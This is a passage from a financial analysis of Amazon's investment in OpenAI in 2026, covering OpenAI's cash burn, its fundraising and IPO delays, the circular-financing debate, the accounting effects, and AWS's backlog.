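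Cash burn is a better guide than the computing bill to how soon OpenAI needs more money, because revenue pays part of that bill. At the cash burn in the latest forecast for 2026, the $35 billion would last about nine months. When Amazon signed the commitment letter, it may have looked like enough for well over a year.

The $35 billion may not last nine months from Amazon's payment. If OpenAI burned cash at the originally forecast rate in the first half of 2026, it used $12.5 billion by June and will use the other $32.5 billion between July and December. At that rate of $5.4 billion a month, $35 billion would last six and a half months. The actual monthly burn in the second half is probably somewhat lower, since a $10.1 billion adjusted loss in the second quarter suggests that OpenAI was already burning more than it had forecast.

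The estimate for 2027 depends heavily on revenue. If revenue doubled to $70 billion instead of tripling to $105 billion, and costs stayed the same, OpenAI would burn another $35 billion, for a total of $75 billion. Amazon's $35 billion would then last less than six months. Costs would probably fall somewhat, because fewer paying customers would need less computing. OpenAI has recently had trouble predicting its revenue. In September it told investors that its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month before, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*.

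OpenAI's revenue forecast for the rest of 2026 looks more cautious. Its second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion was 18% higher than in the first quarter, so first-quarter revenue must have been about $5.7 billion. Adding the third quarter's $10 billion gives $22.4 billion, which leaves $12.6 billion for the fourth quarter to reach $35 billion for the year. OpenAI was already bringing in revenue at about that rate at the end of September.

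### New capacity or existing bills

OpenAI is not known to have disclosed how it used the $35 billion. The closest thing to an explanation is its February announcement of the funding round, *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). The announcement named compute, distribution and capital as the three things OpenAI needed to meet demand, and said the new partnerships would "deepen our infrastructure, and strengthen our balance sheet". It did not assign Amazon's money to any particular use.

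The money probably helped mainly to pay for computing OpenAI had already arranged. OpenAI had included Amazon's full $50 billion in the round it announced in February, and it expanded its AWS contract the same day. When Brockman put OpenAI's computing budget at $50 billion on May 5, Amazon had probably paid little or none of the $35 billion. AWS also did not need the payment to start building. Jassy told CNBC in February that Amazon's projections already included the OpenAI partnership when the company announced $200 billion of capital spending for 2026, GeekWire reported.

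OpenAI also could not have turned the money into much new capacity within a few months. It can take years to build a data centre and connect it to the grid. Broadcom has warned that land, electricity and finished buildings will determine when its chips for OpenAI go into service, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that supply meets only about 70% of demand, according to 鲍 and 张. They also cite a September New York Times report that OpenAI still considered itself very short of computing, more than a month after Amazon had paid in full.

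The argument that Amazon's money added computing capacity depends mostly on timing. OpenAI's spending accelerated in the half-year when the last $21.3 billion arrived, and its forecast for 2026 cash burn rose by about $20 billion, though the similarity of the two amounts is probably a coincidence. But revenue also grew by almost half in the third quarter, and OpenAI must have needed more computing to serve its customers regardless of what Amazon did. OpenAI had also cut its prices aggressively, so it may have needed to supply more computing for each dollar of sales.

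Cash can help a company get computing capacity without being spent on it directly. A supplier that borrows billions to build a data centre for OpenAI has to believe OpenAI can pay rent for many years. OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, so suppliers and their lenders probably look closely at how much cash it has.

In August, a few weeks after Amazon's last payment, OpenAI agreed to take up to about 8 gigawatts at the site in Ohio. Nvidia is backing the first phase with as much as $105 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). Amazon's payment may have made that agreement easier, but it cannot have been enough by itself if the project needed backing worth three times as much.

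The money probably did more to help OpenAI pay for its existing plans than to expand them. Without the $35 billion, OpenAI would have had to raise the money elsewhere or eventually cut its spending, so the investment supports a large amount of computing. There is much less reason to think that getting the money early, in July, led OpenAI to rent more chips in 2026.

### What changed because the money came sooner

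OpenAI expects to list its shares in the first half of 2027, and Amazon would otherwise have had to pay shortly before the listing. If OpenAI lists on schedule, Amazon's July payment came at most about 11 months early, and its second-quarter payment a month or two more.

Suppose that OpenAI would otherwise have received the whole $35 billion ten months later and had borrowed the same amount at 10% in the meantime. It would have paid $2.9 billion of interest, about three weeks' worth of computing at the 2026 rate. By this estimate, the money itself was worth more than eight months of computing to OpenAI, and getting it early was worth three weeks. (The 10% rate is an assumption, though borrowing is expensive for a company without a credit rating.)

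OpenAI might not have needed such a loan in 2026. Without Amazon's $35 billion, it would still have had $75 billion from the investment announced in February, if the other investors paid in full and on time, and it expected to burn $45 billion that year. It expects to burn $85 billion over 2026 and 2027 together, which is $10 billion more than the $75 billion but $25 billion less than the full $110 billion round. OpenAI also had cash from earlier years and has raised more since, so it would probably have needed Amazon's $35 billion in 2027 rather than in the summer of 2026.

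The payment was more valuable as insurance, because until July OpenAI could have lost the unpaid part if its collaboration agreement with Amazon ended. The listing that would have obliged Amazon to pay also took longer than expected. In June, OpenAI was still preparing a confidential filing for an IPO at a target valuation of $1 trillion, according to Stan's report on its 2025 spending. Amazon could reasonably have thought then that it was paying only a few months early.

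In the autumn, Amazon's free cash flow fell further, investors turned against AI shares, and OpenAI struggled to raise money. If Amazon had not already paid, it would still have been bound by the letter, but it might have been less willing to buy shares before it had to.

The early payment has one disadvantage for OpenAI, which can no longer count on $35 billion from Amazon at the time of the IPO. OpenAI could not have refused an elective purchase.

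### Fundraising and IPO plans in December 2026

OpenAI began seeking more money in September, less than two months after Amazon's last payment. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. According to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026), OpenAI had cut the target to about $20 billion by the end of October because some investors had reduced their commitments during a sell-off in AI shares. It also lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion.

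At the start of December, OpenAI had secured about $11 billion in the round and had given investors more time to commit the rest. Amazon's $35 billion was more than three times what OpenAI had secured. A financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients wanted to take part in the round, and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

OpenAI also pushed back its IPO plans over the same months. On August 19, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told employees that it "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner (PYMNTS, *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027*, 2026). By mid-September, OpenAI had ruled out a 2026 listing (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026). In early November, Brockman said that OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be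 ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). On December 1, EconoTimes reported a delay to the first half of 2027 (*OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

OpenAI will need a large amount of new money around that time. The $11 billion covers just over three months of the cash it expects to burn in 2027, and a full $20 billion would cover six months. It also plans to borrow, but two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to go public at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless the mood about AI improves quickly. A listing at a third less than that would value OpenAI at about $830 billion, only slightly below the $852 billion reported in August, when Amazon had just finished buying its shares.

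## Whether the money returns to Amazon as cloud revenue

Some of Amazon's $50 billion will come back to it as AWS revenue, but probably very little did in 2026. OpenAI is spreading its payments to AWS over seven or eight years and spends most of its money with other suppliers.

Critics call this circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products. They are right that Amazon helps pay for its own sales. Critics and defenders of the deal disagree about what OpenAI would have bought without Amazon's money, and about whether revenue from OpenAI's own customers will eventually cover its cloud bill.

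### The criticism

OpenAI has agreed to buy $138 billion of services from AWS. Because it loses money, it has to pay for part of this with money from investors, and Amazon is one of the largest. Amazon gives OpenAI cash, OpenAI returns some of it as payment for computing, and Amazon reports the payment as revenue. Shareholders see fast growth and a large backlog of orders, and may conclude that demand for AI is stronger than it is. Amazon then builds more data centres, which could sit unused if investors stop funding OpenAI.

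Technology investor Charles Fitzgerald made a large part of this argument to Fortune (2025) in December 2025, when Amazon was reportedly considering a $10 billion investment and OpenAI had promised AWS only $38 billion. He called the cloud contract "a fake deal" or, "more politely", a framework. He argued that OpenAI could not afford it and would end up buying much less, and that Amazon's investment would hide the shortfall. Both sums have since grown, but the investment has grown faster, from a proposed 26% of what OpenAI had promised AWS to 36% now.

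In *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) argues that when a huge, established company invests in a startup, other investors become more willing to do the same. He is writing about Anthropic, but his reasoning applies equally to OpenAI. Amazon's investment therefore increases its customer's spending power by more than the amount Amazon puts in. Amazon accounted for 45% of the round that OpenAI announced in February. Baker objects that "paying customers to buy your stuff is not profitable", though he sees nothing wrong in itself with investing in a promising customer.

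Defenders often reply that AWS has many other customers. Zitron (2026), in *The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing (Part Two)*, thinks they exaggerate this. He links to his earlier article on analysts' estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic supply more than 70% of the AI revenue of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

### The defence

On the day of the deal, an interviewer for CNBC (2026) asked both chief executives about the charge that such deals are circular. Altman said he understood the concern. He conceded that the deals would be circular if nobody paid for AI services, but said revenue across the industry was growing extremely quickly. He said companies invest in one another because someone has to pay for the infrastructure before the revenue arrives.

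Jassy treated the investment and the cloud contract as separate decisions. He said that OpenAI would not use Trainium unless it was a good product, and that the chip gave OpenAI 30% to 40% better value for money. He saw the investment as a bet on OpenAI's long-term success.

The sums support part of this defence. Amazon received shares for its money, which it would not have got by giving OpenAI a discount. OpenAI also gets cash from its customers and from other investors, including Nvidia and SoftBank. Even if OpenAI spent every dollar of Amazon's investment on AWS, it would need another $88 billion to fulfil its contracts.

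Some financial analysts also think the critics overstate the danger. Jan Frederik Slijkerman of the bank ING told DW that such partnerships make strategic sense and that he saw no systemic risk to the industry (*AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment*, 2026). Gary Tan of Allspring Global Investments acknowledged that the companies are closely tied together, but thought the largest were strong enough to limit the risk in the near term.

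Amazon's other answer is that it cannot build capacity fast enough to meet demand. In October, Jassy said that AWS was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that "customers are gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). If other customers are already waiting for capacity, Amazon has less need to fund OpenAI's purchases.

### One dollar in both companies' accounts

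The table shows one dollar moving from Amazon to OpenAI and back, assuming that OpenAI pays AWS in advance and that AWS earns its average operating margin (about 39% in the third quarter) on the sale.

| Step | Amazon's accounts | OpenAI's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon buys $1 of shares | Cash falls by $1 and investments rise by $1 | Cash and shareholders' equity rise by $1 |
| OpenAI pays AWS $1 in advance | Cash rises by $1, and Amazon owes $1 of service ("unearned revenue") | Cash falls by $1 and prepaid services rise by $1 |
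| AWS supplies the computing | Amazon records $1 of revenue and about 61 cents of costs | OpenAI records $1 of expense |

Amazon records no revenue from buying the shares, and none from the advance payment until it supplies the service. At the end it has its dollar back and owns a share that cost a dollar, but it has spent 61 cents on chips, electricity and staff, so in effect it has swapped computing that cost it 61 cents for a $1 share.

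If the share keeps its value, Amazon has made a profit of 39 cents overall. If the share becomes worthless, Amazon has lost 61 cents overall, but AWS still reports a dollar of revenue and 39 cents of profit because Amazon would record the lost dollar in non-operating income. A shareholder who looks only at AWS would see the sale but not the loss on the investment that financed it.

American accounting rules generally let a company record an investment in a customer separately from its sales to that customer if it pays a fair price for the shares. If it overpays, it has to subtract the excess from revenue, as it would a discount. Amazon seems to have paid about the same price as the other investors in the round.

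The rules also require Amazon to judge that OpenAI will probably pay before it treats the cloud contract as a source of revenue. That is harder to judge when the customer depends on investors, particularly when the seller is one of them.

OpenAI mixes Amazon's money with its other funds. Amazon's $50 billion is about a third of the $145 billion that OpenAI could expect in 2026 from its customers and the February round. If payments under the first contract are spread evenly, OpenAI pays AWS $5.4 billion a year. If the same share of that came from Amazon, about $1.9 billion of Amazon's money would return to it each year, equal to 1% of AWS's annual sales.

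The same $5.4 billion is about 11% of what OpenAI expected to spend on computing in 2026, so most of Amazon's money has probably gone to other suppliers, including Microsoft, AWS's main competitor.

### AWS's growth and backlog

AWS revenue grew 39.3% in the third quarter to $46 billion, about $13 billion more than a year earlier. OpenAI can explain only a small part of that increase. A quarter of $5.4 billion is about $1.4 billion, and without that amount AWS would still have grown about 35%.

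OpenAI may have paid more than the average. Fortune (2025) reported in November 2025 that AWS aimed to have all the capacity under the first contract running by the end of 2026. But OpenAI's use of Trainium only "begins ramping in 2027", according to Amazon's first-quarter results. Even if OpenAI were already paying the full average of both contracts, $17.9 billion a year, the rest of AWS would have grown about 26%. (Both estimates assume that OpenAI bought almost nothing from AWS in the third quarter of 2025, before it signed the first contract.)

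OpenAI matters much more to AWS's backlog, the revenue that customers have contracted to pay but AWS has not yet earned. The backlog reached $578 billion in the third quarter, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of Amazon's call with analysts. Jassy described the backlog as diversified but did not give OpenAI's share. OpenAI has promised $138 billion, so its share is at most roughly 24%.

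| End of quarter | AWS backlog | $138 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $364 billion | 38% |
| June 2026 | $496 billion | 28% |
| September 2026 | $578 billion | 24% |

The true share is probably somewhat lower, because OpenAI has already used some of the capacity. It could be higher if the agreement OpenAI signed with AWS after July added much to its commitments.

The falling percentages suggest that AWS is becoming less dependent on OpenAI, but not necessarily on Amazon-funded companies as a whole. In April, Amazon announced that Anthropic would secure up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, compared with OpenAI's 2, so Anthropic may account for much of the increase since March. IEEE ComSoc's *Merry-go-round of dog chasing its tail*, a post on an engineering society's blog, estimates that the two companies account for more than $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion backlog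 at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle.

OpenAI and Anthropic's share of AWS's current sales is smaller. In July, Jassy put AWS's AI revenue at more than $25 billion a year, according to a transcript published by VectorShift. That was about 15% of AWS's annualized revenue of $169 billion. If the 70% estimate that Zitron cites holds for Amazon alone, the two companies supplied about a tenth of AWS's revenue.

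They probably contribute more to AWS's growth. Its AI revenue had more than doubled in a year, so it accounted for over a quarter of the increase in AWS's annualized revenue. Jassy said that AI companies also buy a lot of ordinary computing for training and running agents, and AWS may not count that as AI revenue.

### What OpenAI would have bought anyway

OpenAI signed the first contract, for $38 billion, nearly four months before Amazon agreed to invest. This is good evidence that OpenAI wanted AWS capacity for its own reasons, although it may already have hoped for an investment. By December the companies were reportedly discussing one.

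The $100 billion expansion is harder to separate from Amazon's money. The companies signed it on the day of the investment, and Amazon said in its Form 8-K that its affiliates had entered into the cloud arrangement "in connection with" the share purchase. A month earlier, in a different interview with CNBC (2026), Jassy had given an explanation of why such deals were common that was close to the critics' description. He said that AI companies "need money for the compute" and that the companies supplying it want both to serve them and to invest in them.

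Even without Amazon's investment, OpenAI would almost certainly have bought a lot of computing capacity. Altman said in February that the company did not have enough to support the growth it expected. The investment more likely influenced OpenAI's choice of supplier, particularly its decision to commit to 2 gigawatts of Trainium instead of buying more Nvidia capacity.

If Trainium offers 30% to 40% better value, as Amazon claims, OpenAI had a good reason to choose it even without an investment. OpenAI also seems to have wanted some protection, since the expanded contract includes "contractual obligations related to the performance of AWS chips", according to Amazon's first-quarter report. A customer that was only passing money back to its investor would have had little reason to negotiate such terms.

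AWS is also short of capacity, so Amazon probably did not have to invest $50 billion to fill its data centres. In July, Jassy said that customers had already reserved most of AWS's capacity for 2027 and some of its capacity for 2028.

But some of the customers in the queue are AI companies backed by Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, so the queue is only partly independent evidence of demand. If investors stopped funding these companies, the shortage could shrink quickly. Jassy described demand as concentrated at two ends, with AI companies and a few very popular applications at one and businesses using AI to cut costs at the other. He expects established companies' everyday software to become the largest source of demand, but most of that software does not use AI yet.

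### Whether OpenAI's customers can cover the contract

An average year's payment under OpenAI's $38 billion contract with AWS is roughly 15% of the revenue OpenAI expects in 2026, so Fitzgerald's remark that OpenAI would have to win the lottery to pay for it now looks too pessimistic. Amazon also calls the contract a "commitment", which suggests something firmer than a framework, although it warns in its report that customers' usage will affect when AWS earns the money.

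The two contracts' average annual cost would equal about half of OpenAI's 2026 revenue. OpenAI could manage that if its revenue tripled in 2027, as it forecasts, and AWS were its only large supplier, but it has promised much more to other companies. It was still spending about twice its revenue in the third quarter, so for now investors pay for a large part of what it buys from AWS.

By Altman's own test, the arrangement is partly circular today. It will become less so if OpenAI's revenue catches up with its costs, and his defence depends on the forecast that it will. Jassy was more cautious in January, when he said of investments like these, "whether the investments end well or not, we'll have to see".

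### What Amazon would lose if OpenAI failed

Amazon would lose an investment and a customer at the same time. The shares cost $50 billion, a little over eight months of AWS's operating profit at the third-quarter rate. Writing them off would badly hurt Amazon's reported profit but wouldn't threaten the company. Thrift points to a smaller example from 2022, when a fall in the value of Amazon's stake in the electric carmaker Rivian helped push Amazon to a $2.7 billion net loss despite an operating profit.

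The maximum loss that Amazon reports on its investments leaves out lost cloud sales and idle equipment. According to Jassy, AWS takes a little less than three years to recover the cost of its servers and networking equipment, and now rents out most of its AI capacity for at least five years. If OpenAI stopped paying after two years, AWS would still have to recover nearly a third of that cost from other customers. The buildings are less of a problem because AWS expects to use them for more than 30 years.

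AWS could easily have found other customers in late 2026. Jassy said in October that it was renting out short-term capacity on the previous generation of Trainium at higher prices than in the first half of the year. But OpenAI would be most likely to fail during a general slump in AI, when other customers would be cutting back too. Anthropic's shares would probably fall in the same slump, and Amazon has far more recorded gains to lose on them. Baker estimates that rising Anthropic shares produced about half of Amazon's income in the first nine months of 2026.

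### How Nvidia's position differs

Nvidia promised OpenAI $30 billion in the same round, but its money takes a much longer route back than Amazon's. OpenAI pays AWS directly, whereas Nvidia sells chips to manufacturers, which sell servers to the cloud companies that rent computing to OpenAI. Zitron admits that this chain makes it hard to explain how the money circles back.

Nvidia generally earns its revenue when it delivers the chips, so it keeps the sale even if OpenAI fails a year later and another company is left with the hardware. AWS owns its equipment and earns revenue only as OpenAI uses it. Amazon is therefore less able to report a large sale before it knows whether the customer can keep paying.

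Nvidia takes on another kind of risk by guaranteeing OpenAI's obligations. In early August, DW described reports that Nvidia might guarantee almost $250 billion for a data centre project, and Nvidia later agreed to back the first phase of the Ohio site with up to $105 billion. A guarantee costs Nvidia nothing as long as OpenAI pays, but if OpenAI could not pay, Nvidia might owe more than twice what Amazon invested, just as it was losing chip sales. Amazon can lose at most the $50 billion it has already spent on its OpenAI shares.

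### Whether paying early makes a difference

OpenAI had already expanded its cloud contract in February, so Amazon's payment in July did not increase what OpenAI owed AWS under it.

The early payment is also unlikely to have caused the faster growth in the third quarter. AWS revenue rose $3.7 billion from the second quarter, but AWS earns revenue by supplying computing, and it was already short of capacity. Even if OpenAI had used Amazon's money to pay in advance, AWS could not have counted the payment as revenue until it delivered the service.

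The reason for the payment matters more to the critics' case. Jassy told CNBC in February that the rest of the investment would come "when certain milestones are met". Amazon was keeping a promise if OpenAI had met them, but if not, it chose to give a large customer $35 billion that it did not yet owe, which looks more like financial support.

Amazon took on the full risk of the investment before it had billed OpenAI for most of the AWS services. OpenAI will probably have spent the $35 billion by mid-2027, while its use of Trainium is still growing, so it will have to pay for most of its Trainium capacity with money from customers or new investors.
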